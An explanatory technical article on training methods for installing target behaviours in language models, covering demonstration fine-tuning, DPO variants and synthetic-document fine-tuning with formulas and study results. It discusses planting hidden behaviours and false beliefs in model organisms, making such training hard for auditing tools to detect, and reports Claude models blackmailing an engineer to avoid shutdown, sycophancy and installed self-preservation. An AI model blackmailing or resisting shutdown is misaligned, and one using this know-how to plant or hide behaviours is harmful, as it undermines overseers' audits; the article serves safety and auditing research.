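# Installing a Target Behaviour in a Post-Trained Language Model: Methods and Trade-offs

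## What does it mean to install a behaviour, and how is success measured?

Installing a behaviour means training a language model a little further so that it picks up one specific habit, called the target behaviour, while the rest of its conduct changes as little as possible. The starting point is usually a post-trained model, which has already been through instruction and preference training and works as an assistant. The target behaviour may be a preference, a character trait, a house rule or a flaw that researchers plant deliberately for testing. It normally has a trigger, which is the kind of prompt or context in which it should appear. For example, a supermarket might want its assistant to suggest seasonal produce when customers ask about dinner, but not when they ask about a refund.

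There are three main ways to install a behaviour. Demonstration fine-tuning trains the model on example responses that show the behaviour. Follow-on preference tuning adds a short training stage to the finished model, using pairs of responses in which only the preferred one shows the behaviour. Integrated preference tuning mixes such pairs into the original preference data and reruns the main preference stage from an earlier version of the model. Some developers also use synthetic-document fine-tuning, which is similar to demonstration fine-tuning but trains the model on generated articles, adverts or reports that describe or imply the behaviour.

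### The stages a model passes through

OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute has published its data and recipes, and much of the evidence on installed behaviours comes from this model. It has about one billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the later part of its training and described the order of the stages in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 4 trillion tokens of text. A shorter mid-training stage continues on another 50 billion. The resulting model can continue a document but does not yet work well as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers to instructions.

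The next stage is preference tuning. OLMo uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs (a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response) and needs no separate model to score the responses. The final stage is two rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. The first round uses maths and instruction-following prompts, and the second uses only maths. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same three post-training stages for the next generation of the model, except that a language model grades some of the answers during reinforcement learning.

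A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the public checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B in order: the base model, an SFT checkpoint, a DPO checkpoint, a first reinforcement-learning checkpoint and the final Instruct model. A researcher can resume training from any of them. The loss is the number that training reduces. In SFT, it is low when the model gives the example answer a high probability, and in DPO, it is low when the model has shifted probability from the rejected response towards the chosen one. An adapter, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

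Integrated preference tuning depends on having the right checkpoint. The developer needs the model as it stood just before preference tuning, the original preference data (378,301 pairs for OLMo 2 1B) and enough compute to go through all of it again. Any reinforcement learning that came afterwards would need a rerun too. The company that trained the model has all this; someone who downloaded the finished weights usually has none of it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, compared the three methods and met this limit with their second model, Google's gemma-3-1b-it. They had to give it a stand-in main stage built on OLMo's preference data. With OLMo itself they could start the integrated runs from the real SFT checkpoint and the follow-on runs from the real DPO checkpoint. (So the "finished" model in their study is the one before reinforcement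 learning.)

### Who installs behaviours, and why

Some of this is product and character work. OpenAI gave ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality and trained for it with a reward for playful style. Anthropic has published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in it that the document plays a crucial role in training. *Open Character Training* (2025) gives a recipe that outsiders can follow. A model with a list of character traits in its instructions writes responses in character. The DPO data include those responses but not the instructions, so the trained model has to show the character without being asked.

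Safety training uses the same tools for more serious behaviours. Anthropic found that its models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained against this with synthetic documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The target behaviour is a broad disposition that the developers want to appear even in situations that the training data doesn't cover.

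Model organisms, a term borrowed from biology, are models that researchers have deliberately given a known behaviour. If an auditing tool cannot find a flaw planted on purpose, there is little reason to trust it with flaws that arose by accident. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, point out that alignment training and model-organism research often pursue the same training goals but are treated as separate fields, and they show that some lessons apply to both. One of their test behaviours, putting every final answer in a box, stands in for rules that a business might want a model to follow at all times, such as a customer-service assistant always naming the company it works for.

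These groups want somewhat different things. A company with a house rule wants the model to obey the rule and otherwise behave as before, whereas a safety team wants the behaviour to generalise as widely as is sensible. Builders of model organisms want a model that could plausibly have come out of ordinary training. Most direct comparisons of methods come from this last group and use small models and harmless behaviours, so applying the results to a large commercial assistant requires extrapolation.

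### Behaviour rate and leakage

The basic measure is the behaviour rate, the share of responses to trigger prompts that show the target behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, write it as

$$r(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{trig}}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{M(x) \in Y(x)\}\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt drawn from the trigger prompts $D_{\text{trig}}$, $M(x)$ is the model's response, $Y(x)$ is the set of responses that count as showing the behaviour, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the response falls in that set and 0 if it does not. In practice the researcher collects $n$ responses, counts the $k$ that show the behaviour and reports $k/n$. The standard error is roughly $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. Szablewski and colleagues used 435 trigger prompts with one response to each, which gives an error of about two percentage points for a rate near 80%.

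Leakage is the target behaviour appearing on prompts where it should not. The formula is the same with a different source of prompts:

$$\ell(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{off}}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{M(x) \in Y(x)\}\big]$$

The result depends on the choice of $D_{\text{off}}$. Szablewski and colleagues took 1,000 general chat prompts and removed any on the trigger's subject. Wang and colleagues, who planted demographic biases in a medical question-answering model, kept the subject and changed only the trigger, using the same kind of clinical case with a patient of a different sex, age or race. The second test is harder, because a model that brings up submarines in every conversation about ships, even civilian ones, could do well on general chat prompts but badly on prompts that narrowly miss the trigger.

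Even a small leakage rate can matter, because most prompts don't contain the trigger. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's traffic contains the trigger, the behaviour rate is 80% and leakage is 1%. Out of 10,000 prompts, 100 contain the trigger and produce 80 appearances of the behaviour, while the other 9,900 produce 99. More than half of the appearances are then leakage. Finding no appearances in 1,000 control prompts is still compatible with a true leakage rate of up to about 0.3%.

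OpenAI saw a version of this in ChatGPT. Its reward for the "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The habit was concentrated where the reward applied, but a third of the mentions came from elsewhere. Some of those were presumably legitimate, such as answers to questions about fantasy novels, but OpenAI also found that during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality prompt.

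At this scale, another language model usually judges whether a response shows the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash and checked it against labelled examples. It agreed with the labels about 99% of the time for false cake facts and for submarines, but only 88.6% of the time for favouring Italian food, where mentioning lasagne is hard to distinguish from preferring it. An error rate that high is a concern when the behaviour rate itself is only about 11%. However, the unmodified model scored just 3.0% on the same prompts, so the judge can have wrongly found a preference in at most about 3% of its ordinary answers. Most of the judge's mistakes are probably misses, so the true rate may be somewhat higher than the reported one.

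### Why the baseline matters

A behaviour rate means little without the model's rate before training. Szablewski and colleagues measured the behaviour in both the unmodified OLMo model and the trained ones. The figures below are for integrated preference tuning, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Target behaviour | Unmodified model | After training | Rise in points | After ÷ before |
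|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions submarines in military contexts | 20.7% | 80.5% | 59.8 | 3.9 |
| Favours Italian food in food contexts | 3.0% | 11.5% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| States false facts about baking cakes | 3.2% | 30.6% | 27.4 | 9.6 |

The submarine and Italian habits rose by almost the same multiple of their baselines, although the final rate for submarines is about seven times as high. The original model already mentioned submarines in one in five of its responses about military matters. The cake facts rank second by points and first by ratio. No single column is the right measure. The rise in points is closest to what a user would notice. The ratio better reflects how far training moved the model from its old habits, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is near zero. The Italian result also shows that an "installed" behaviour can be absent from almost nine in ten responses. The change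 is still real, at about five standard errors above the baseline.

The choice of baseline checkpoint also matters, because the main training stages can themselves install behaviours. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreeing with the user to please them, more than doubled during the ordinary DPO stage and remained high through reinforcement learning. Anyone who added sycophancy data to the DPO stage and compared the result with the SFT checkpoint would credit their data with an increase that would have happened anyway. The fair baseline for integrated preference tuning is the same stage run without the behaviour data.

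### Comparing methods at equal strength

Suppose one method yields a behaviour rate of 90% and another 40%, but the first model also leaks more and is worse at chat. The method may cause these side effects, or the developer may have trained the first model harder. With almost any recipe, more data or a higher learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) strengthens the behaviour, and the side effects tend to grow with it. Many comparisons don't control for this. AuditBench, a public collection of models with hidden behaviours, varies the training recipe without holding the behaviour rate fixed, and Szablewski and colleagues argue that differences between such models therefore have no clear explanation.

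Their own study first fixes the rate. It covers three harmless behaviours: eight false facts about cake baking (such as setting the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F, or using butter straight from the freezer), a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines. For each behaviour they trained models with seven recipes. One is integrated preference tuning. The other six are follow-on preference tuning, demonstration fine-tuning and synthetic-document fine-tuning, each run once on behaviour data alone and once with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. They applied every recipe to both OLMo 2 1B and gemma-3-1b-it, using full fine-tuning throughout.

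The recipes share much of their content. The demonstrations are the follow-on preference pairs without the rejected responses. For the cake facts, the integrated and follow-on runs draw on the same pairs, and the two responses in each pair differ only in the one false fact. In the integrated runs, the behaviour data make up between 1.2% (Italian food) and about 2.4% (cake facts) of the preference data.

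The researchers then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the recipes gave similar behaviour rates. In the submarine family on OLMo, follow-on preference tuning reached 74.9% with 368 pairs, and demonstration fine-tuning reached 75.2% with 1,040 examples. The integrated run reached 80.5% with 385,283 pairs, nearly all of them about other things. On held-out test prompts, the recipes in the main comparison were within about six points of the integrated one, except for the two OLMo models that learned the cake facts from synthetic documents, which reached 23.4% and 24.4% compared with 30.6% for the integrated one. The match is looser across repeat runs. When the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, one rerun gave 33.6% for integrated preference tuning and 24.1% for follow-on preference tuning with mixed data.

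With strength held roughly equal, the remaining differences between models give some evidence about the effects of the installation method. Szablewski and colleagues found large differences in how easily tools could read the behaviour from the models' internal states. However, matching hides any advantage one method has in reaching a high rate. The study also matched each behaviour at only one level, so nobody knows whether the ranking of methods would hold at twice the rate. Wang and colleagues instead kept every checkpoint whose behaviour rate was above a minimum with the trigger and below a maximum without it, and compared methods within that pool. This is easier than matching when there are many training runs, but the models in the pool can still differ in strength.

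Even with matching, a behaviour rate can be badly misleading when the aim is a broad disposition and the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Szablewski and colleagues drew both sets of prompts from the same collections, so they measured the behaviour only on familiar kinds of prompt. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on dilemmas that resembled their own test for blackmail and sabotage. The measured rate of misbehaviour fell, but scores on a separate automated audit did not improve to match. Training on a quite different dataset, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical problems, brought the same gain on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. Testing on prompts like those used in training is fine for a house rule about refunds, but not for honesty or a reluctance to blackmail people.

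### A wider checklist

Two models can show a behaviour at the same rate and still be very different. Wang and colleagues give an example of two models from Szablewski and colleagues' cake family that have equal rates on the trigger prompts. When asked an ordinary chat question, one answers normally and the other starts repeating itself. Wang and colleagues therefore propose five checks, four of which compare the trained model with the original.

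| Check | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate | Trigger prompts, and similar prompts with the trigger removed | High on the first, low on the second |
| Knowledge | MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects | Accuracy no lower than the original model's |
| Chat quality | MT-Bench, in which a language model grades responses to chat questions | Grade no lower than the original model's |
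| Natural reasoning text | A language model guesses which of the two models wrote a worked maths solution | Guesses no better than chance |
| Natural activations | Words decoded from the activation difference | None related to the target behaviour |

The activation difference in the last row is the difference between the internal states of the changed and the original model on the same text. Wang and colleagues average it over 10,000 web passages unrelated to the behaviour, turn it into candidate words, and have a language model count how many relate to the subject of the training. If the difference yields baking words for a model that learned about cakes, even on unrelated passages, the training is easy to detect in the model's internal states.

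To put the four comparisons on one scale, they convert each to a score on which 1 means indistinguishable from the original model. Knowledge and chat quality are simple ratios with a ceiling of 1. For reasoning text, if the guesser is right with frequency $d$, the score is

$$s = \min\big(2(1-d),\, 1\big)$$

so that coin-flip guessing gives 1, being right three times in four gives 0.5, and never being wrong gives 0. For activations the score is one minus the share of related words.

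Earlier work mostly measured only the behaviour rate, the first row of the table. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven previous studies of model organisms, all of which reported a behaviour rate. Four reported a knowledge test, one examined reasoning text and one examined activations in full. None gave chat quality more than partial treatment. They list the study by Szablewski and colleagues among those that reported only the behaviour rate, which is slightly unfair, since it also measured leakage and screened a sample of outputs for basic coherence. The coherence screen is a weak test, though, and the cake model that repeats itself passed it.

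Knowledge tests are a weak substitute for the other checks on the list. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested several public collections of model organisms and found that many kept their MMLU scores but became worse at following precise instructions and less consistent in their stated preferences. One reader objected that part of this is not a defect, because a model with a strongly poetic character should be expected to follow formatting instructions less exactly, which is roughly what its makers asked for. The objection also applies to the checklist, which counts any difference from the original model as a loss. That is reasonable for a model organism that should pass as an ordinary assistant. But a company installing a new personality wants some of that difference, and has to decide beforehand which changes in chat style belong to the target behaviour and which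 count as damage.

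## How does fine-tuning on demonstrations install a behaviour?

Demonstration fine-tuning uses the same procedure as the SFT stage that helped turn the model into an assistant, but with a much narrower dataset. The data doesn't mark which parts of a response are the behaviour and which are incidental wording, so the model learns whatever the examples have in common, which is usually more than the behaviour.

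### The loss and its gradient

For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the response tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the demonstration's next token, given the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens. The loss normally excludes the prompt tokens.

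The model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_a$ for every token $a$ in its vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of one token's loss $\ell_t$ with respect to these scores, which for each token comes to

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_a} = \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}\{a = y_t\}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's predicted probability, minus one if it is the demonstrated token. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the demonstrated token's score up and all the others down.

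Suppose a demonstration teaches the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, and treat each number as a single token. After "preheat the oven to", the model gives 3% to "450" and 90% to "350". The loss is $-\ln 0.03 = 3.51$. The gradient is -0.97 on "450" and +0.90 on "350", and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining +0.07. As *SRFT* (2025) points out, the downward push on each alternative is proportional to its current probability, so most of it falls on "350", the model's old answer. Elsewhere in the demonstration, the next token is "the", to which the model already gave 90%. The loss there is 0.105 and the gradient on "the" is -0.10, so the surprising token has almost ten times the gradient of the expected one.

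This is why the method can install behaviour that the model almost never shows. *InfoSFT* (2026) makes the same point about whole responses by treating SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. In that reading, the reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a demonstration and zero for every other response. The reward is therefore larger when the model was less likely to write the demonstration itself.

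A token can be surprising for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. In a 200-token demonstration where one token carries the false temperature, that token accounts for about 14% of the total loss if the model gives each of the other 199 tokens a probability of 90%. If someone else wrote the text in an unfamiliar style, and the model gives those 199 tokens only 50% each, the share falls to about 2.5%. Most of the training pressure then goes into copying the style. Pressure from random differences in wording partly cancels out across examples, but pressure from a consistent style adds up, just as it does for a consistent behaviour.

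One response is to give surprising tokens less weight. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) analyses a version that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. In the cake example, this shrinks the gradient on "450" from 0.97 to about 0.03, but on "the" only from 0.10 to 0.09. This protects the model's existing style but would also slow the learning of any behaviour that consists of unlikely tokens.

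This conflict is probably more serious for some behaviours than for others. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on answers that Claude Opus had written from the viewpoint of a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make the model less self-interested. The original model misbehaved in roughly 40–46% of test scenarios about murder and data theft, and the trained model in 2–3%. When they left the 5% of tokens that were least likely under the original model out of the loss, the rate was still only 4.3%, and the model kept more of its general ability. So a model can learn a broad outlook without being trained on those tokens, but it might not learn a single false temperature, because the temperature could be one of them.

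### Where the demonstrations come from

People wrote many of the demonstrations that first made language models useful as assistants. Human-written examples are slow and expensive to collect, and they reflect their writers' habits of length, tone and spelling. But they can demonstrate behaviours that no available model produces reliably. The studies discussed here mostly use model-written demonstrations, which are cheap enough to produce by the thousand.

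Demonstrations usually come from a stronger model. Szablewski and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to write them for much smaller models. For Italian food and submarines, they started from existing chat data. A language model labelled items until it had found at least 1,000 with the trigger and 1,000 without it, which took between 7,000 and 20,000 labels. They then used a simple classifier trained on those labels to search the rest of the dataset, and Gemini rewrote the matching responses to add the behaviour. For the cake facts, Gemini wrote both the prompts and the responses from scratch.

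The choice between rewriting and writing from scratch affects how much data the developer needs. Szablewski and colleagues made a second set of submarine demonstrations entirely from generated text. It took 2,688 of these to reach a behaviour rate of 74.3%, compared with 1,040 rewritten ones to reach 75.2%, even though training on the generated set used a learning rate two and a half times as high. They didn't establish which feature of the data caused the difference.

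Text from a stronger model carries that model's phrasing and way of reasoning along with the behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy separated the effect of the author from that of the content by having either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite the same initial answers. The GPT-4.1 versions installed stronger concern for animal welfare and stronger self-preservation, but somewhat reduced the student's general ability. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 caused a similar reduction, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model caused little. The reduction was larger for teachers whose text was less probable under the student. This is what we would expect from the gradient, but it is only a correlation, since the teachers differ in other ways too.

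A developer can avoid most of the foreign style by having the model write its own demonstrations. In prompt distillation, also called context distillation, the developer gives the model an instruction $s$, such as "suggest seasonal produce when customers ask about dinner", and collects its answers. Training then uses the same questions and answers with the instruction removed. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) has a similar arrangement in which the model acting as teacher sees a question and a grading rubric, while the student sees only the question. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training, the average loss over such answers is

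$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid s,x)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \text{constant}$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. Training reduces this divergence, which moves the model without the instruction towards how it behaved with the instruction. Most tokens are already likely without the instruction, so the unlikely ones are mainly those the instruction changed.

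A model that writes its own demonstrations can only show behaviour it manages to produce when told to. When Qwen3-32B wrote the impermanence answers itself, its rate of misbehaviour fell to about 12%, compared with 2–3% when Opus wrote them.

The method also copies any side effects of the instruction. Szablewski and colleagues found that small models given an instruction showed the target behaviour on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, even after several attempts to improve the wording. Students taught by these prompted models showed it on up to 3.2% of unrelated prompts, compared with at most 1.3% for students whose teachers had been trained to show the behaviour. The difference may be larger without screening, because they had already rejected students that exceeded 1.5% on a validation set.

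*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the student model write answers without the instruction, then trains it to move its token probabilities towards those of a model that has the instruction. In the older method, the instructed model writes the answers. The on-policy student is corrected on text it would produce itself, including its mistakes, whereas plain demonstrations only train it to continue somebody else's good answers.

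The remaining source is another model that already has the behaviour in its weights. The developer collects its ordinary answers to trigger prompts and trains the new model on them. This can transfer a behaviour at almost full strength. For instance, a Gemma teacher brought up submarines in 74.3% of its responses about military matters, and its OLMo student did so in 74.5%. The student also inherits the teacher's general style and any flaws in those answers. Such students are harder for some auditing tools to read. Szablewski and colleagues always paired a teacher with a student from a different model family to avoid subliminal learning, in which a model passes on traits through text that has no visible connection with them. The drawback of this source is that someone has to install the behaviour in the teacher first.

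### How many examples it takes

Szablewski and colleagues matched behaviour rates across methods, so their final settings show roughly how much data each behaviour required. The table lists the OLMo runs that trained only on behaviour data, each for one epoch.

| Target behaviour | Demonstrations | Behaviour rate | Synthetic documents | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3,584 | 30.6% | 960 | 23.4% |
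| Submarines | 1,040 | 75.2% | 384 | 74.9% |
| Italian food | 1,632 | 11.3% | 224 | 11.5% |

The training runs were short. With 16 examples per update, the demonstration runs took between 65 and 224 updates, and the Italian documents took 14. Gemma sometimes needed less training, and learned the submarine habit from 240 demonstrations at the same learning rate. These figures are a starting point, so developers would still need to measure the behaviour rate during training. If every demonstration shows the behaviour, training keeps raising its probability towards 100%, so the final rate depends on when training stops.

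The submarine and Italian document runs used learning rates about three times as high as the corresponding demonstration runs, so the table doesn't show that one document is as effective as several demonstrations. The cake runs shared a learning rate, but the documents produced a weaker behaviour than the demonstrations. The submarine documents also affected answers to unrelated prompts. A language model given no information about the training could partly infer the habit from those answers, so Szablewski and colleagues left the models trained on the submarine documents out of their main results.

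### Synthetic documents

Synthetic-document fine-tuning uses the same loss but replaces the conversations with texts that look like ordinary pretraining data. There is no user prompt, so in the standard form the loss covers every token of the document. Szablewski and colleagues used documents such as news articles, advertisements and résumés, which conveyed the behaviour indirectly.

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) describes how to generate such a collection. The developer writes a "universe context", a detailed account of a world in which the desired claim is true, and extracts key facts from it. For each fact, a language model lists the types of document that might mention it, proposes specific documents of each type, writes several versions of each and revises them. The main experiments trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents.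 The method inserted all but the most implausible claims.

The documents don't need to be especially realistic. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with the universe context and state the claim more directly helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference. Simple paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much worse when the model had to apply it in another task.

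Those other tasks show how training on descriptions can change a model's behaviour. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about a world in which cakes bake at 450°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. The model used the false temperature in its work, although the documents contained no such requests. The assistant uses the same weights that were trained on the documents, so a change in what the model treats as true can affect what it does. *Social Priors* (2026) surveys earlier work showing that models act on statements they have seen only in training, and lists subjects that researchers have targeted, including the model's own situation and the way AI systems behave. Documents about how AI systems behave are the most useful for installing a character trait, because the developer can describe an assistant that has the trait.

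Some behaviours don't depend on a belief of this kind. Training on an advertisement that mentions submarines, without stating that an assistant should do so, probably strengthens a general association between military subjects and submarines, which then shows up in the model's answers.

Documents may work better partly because the training loss covers more of their tokens. Slocum and colleagues also taught their false facts through generated conversations. The model learned the facts less well than from documents when the loss covered only the assistant's words, as is usual, but equally well when it also covered the user's words. The document format may therefore matter less than whether the loss covers all the text that contains the claim.

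Studies have used very different numbers of documents. Slocum and colleagues found that false beliefs typically emerged in Llama 3.3 70B after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. They used 40,000 in their main runs, which cost around $80 per subject to generate. Szablewski and colleagues needed only 224 to 960, but their models were far smaller, they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and they stopped at modest behaviour rates. Slocum and colleagues wanted the model to hold a belief consistently across many kinds of question, and it isn't safe to assume that a few hundred documents would be enough for that.

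### Where the method breaks

Demonstrations can teach the outward form of a behaviour better than what it is supposed to express. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on everyday sentences written in an emotional tone. A judge recognised the intended emotion in 73.5% of the model's open-ended writing, but the model chose that emotion only 46.7% of the time when asked about its current emotional state in a multiple-choice question. Prompting with an instruction and a few examples scored 87.3% and 100% on the same two tests. This comparison slightly favours prompting, because the instruction names the emotion and so makes the multiple-choice question easy. Still, the result is consistent with the fine-tuned model having learned how an angry or joyful person writes without connecting that to questions about its own state.

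The examples also may not show when the behaviour should appear. If every example contains it, the model can reduce the loss by making it more likely everywhere, and nothing in the data penalises it on other prompts. Slocum and colleagues saw this in models trained on synthetic documents alone. One set of documents described a successful trial of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and the resulting model could mention the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web text and marking the synthetic documents with a fixed tag reduced such mentions, apparently because the model could then tie the habit to the tag.

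The same ambiguity can make a behaviour too narrow. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on maths solutions with boxed final answers, hoping that it would box every answer. Every example fit both "box every answer" and "box answers in maths", and the model boxed its answers to questions outside maths only 10.3% of the time. Stating the rule in the training responses helped a great deal.

Finally, demonstrations contain no explicit examples of what to avoid. The gradient lowers the probability of every token the demonstration didn't use, whether that token belongs to the old behaviour or to a good paraphrase. The model therefore learns to favour one particular wording, which *ProFit* (2026) calls "surface-form overfitting". Documents that say what is false or forbidden cannot easily supply the missing information. *Social Priors* notes that models can adopt claims even when the training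 documents mark them as false, so its own documents state everything affirmatively.

In the cake experiments, each demonstration left out a readily available rejected response that showed exactly which words mattered. Preference tuning retains this information because it keeps both the preferred and the rejected response.

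## How does a short preference-tuning stage install a behaviour?

Follow-on preference tuning is usually a short DPO run on the finished model. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two responses in each pair, so what they share has less influence than it would in a demonstration. For the same reason, training can succeed even as the chosen response becomes less likely.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

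In the older form of preference training, developers first train a reward model $r(x,y)$, which scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. They then use reinforcement learning to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They started from the known exact solution to this problem:

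$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

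DPO then assumes that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_w$ to the rejected response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. The loss for a pair is the negative log of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big]$$

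Here $\Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the change in a response's log-probability since this stage began, and $m$ is the scaled margin. Training requires only the preference pairs and the two models, so the model being trained doesn't have to generate responses.

A developer who is installing a behaviour usually has no judge and marks the response with the behaviour as chosen. That response is then always preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. As with demonstrations, the final strength of the behaviour depends on when training stops.

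### The gradient, the reference model and beta

The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The weight shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

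At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ for every pair, even if the model strongly favours the rejected response. The loss measures only how far the model has moved since then. In the false baking temperature example, the model puts 3% on "450" and 90% on "350", a gap of 3.4 nats (a nat is one unit of natural-log probability, so gaining one multiplies a probability by about 2.7). With $\beta = 0.05$, closing that gap completely reduces the loss only to 0.61. The loss can therefore fall noticeably while the model still prefers its old answer.

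The choice of $\beta$ determines how much the model changes before the gradient fades. The weight on a pair drops to a tenth of its starting value when the scaled margin reaches about 2.9. This takes a change of 59 nats in the gap between the two responses at $\beta = 0.05$, which Szablewski and colleagues used for all their follow-on runs, and 2.9 nats at $\beta = 1$. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, describes high values as conservative and low values as aggressive. It suggests starting near 1, although its worked example uses 0.1.

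### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Suppose that $\beta = 0.05$ and that training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 nats and lowers the rejected one's by 6. The scaled margin is $0.05 \times 8 = 0.4$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. The margin and loss would be the same if the chosen response lost 2 nats and the rejected one lost 10, but the chosen response would then be about one seventh as likely as before, instead of about seven times as likely.

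*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the second outcome likelihood displacement. The loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the chosen responses, and the lost probability goes to other responses. This is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen ones, and the paper calls it catastrophic if they mean something quite different.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect" that is part of the explanation. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and a training step only pushes down the third, the raw scores of the other two rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the leading token gains most. After one step of size 1 on the raw scores, the probabilities are 95.9%, 3.8% and 0.3%. The second token has lost about half its probability, although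 nothing pushed it down directly. A chosen response that is also unlikely, for example because another model wrote it, can lose probability in the same way, and the upward push on it may not be enough to compensate.

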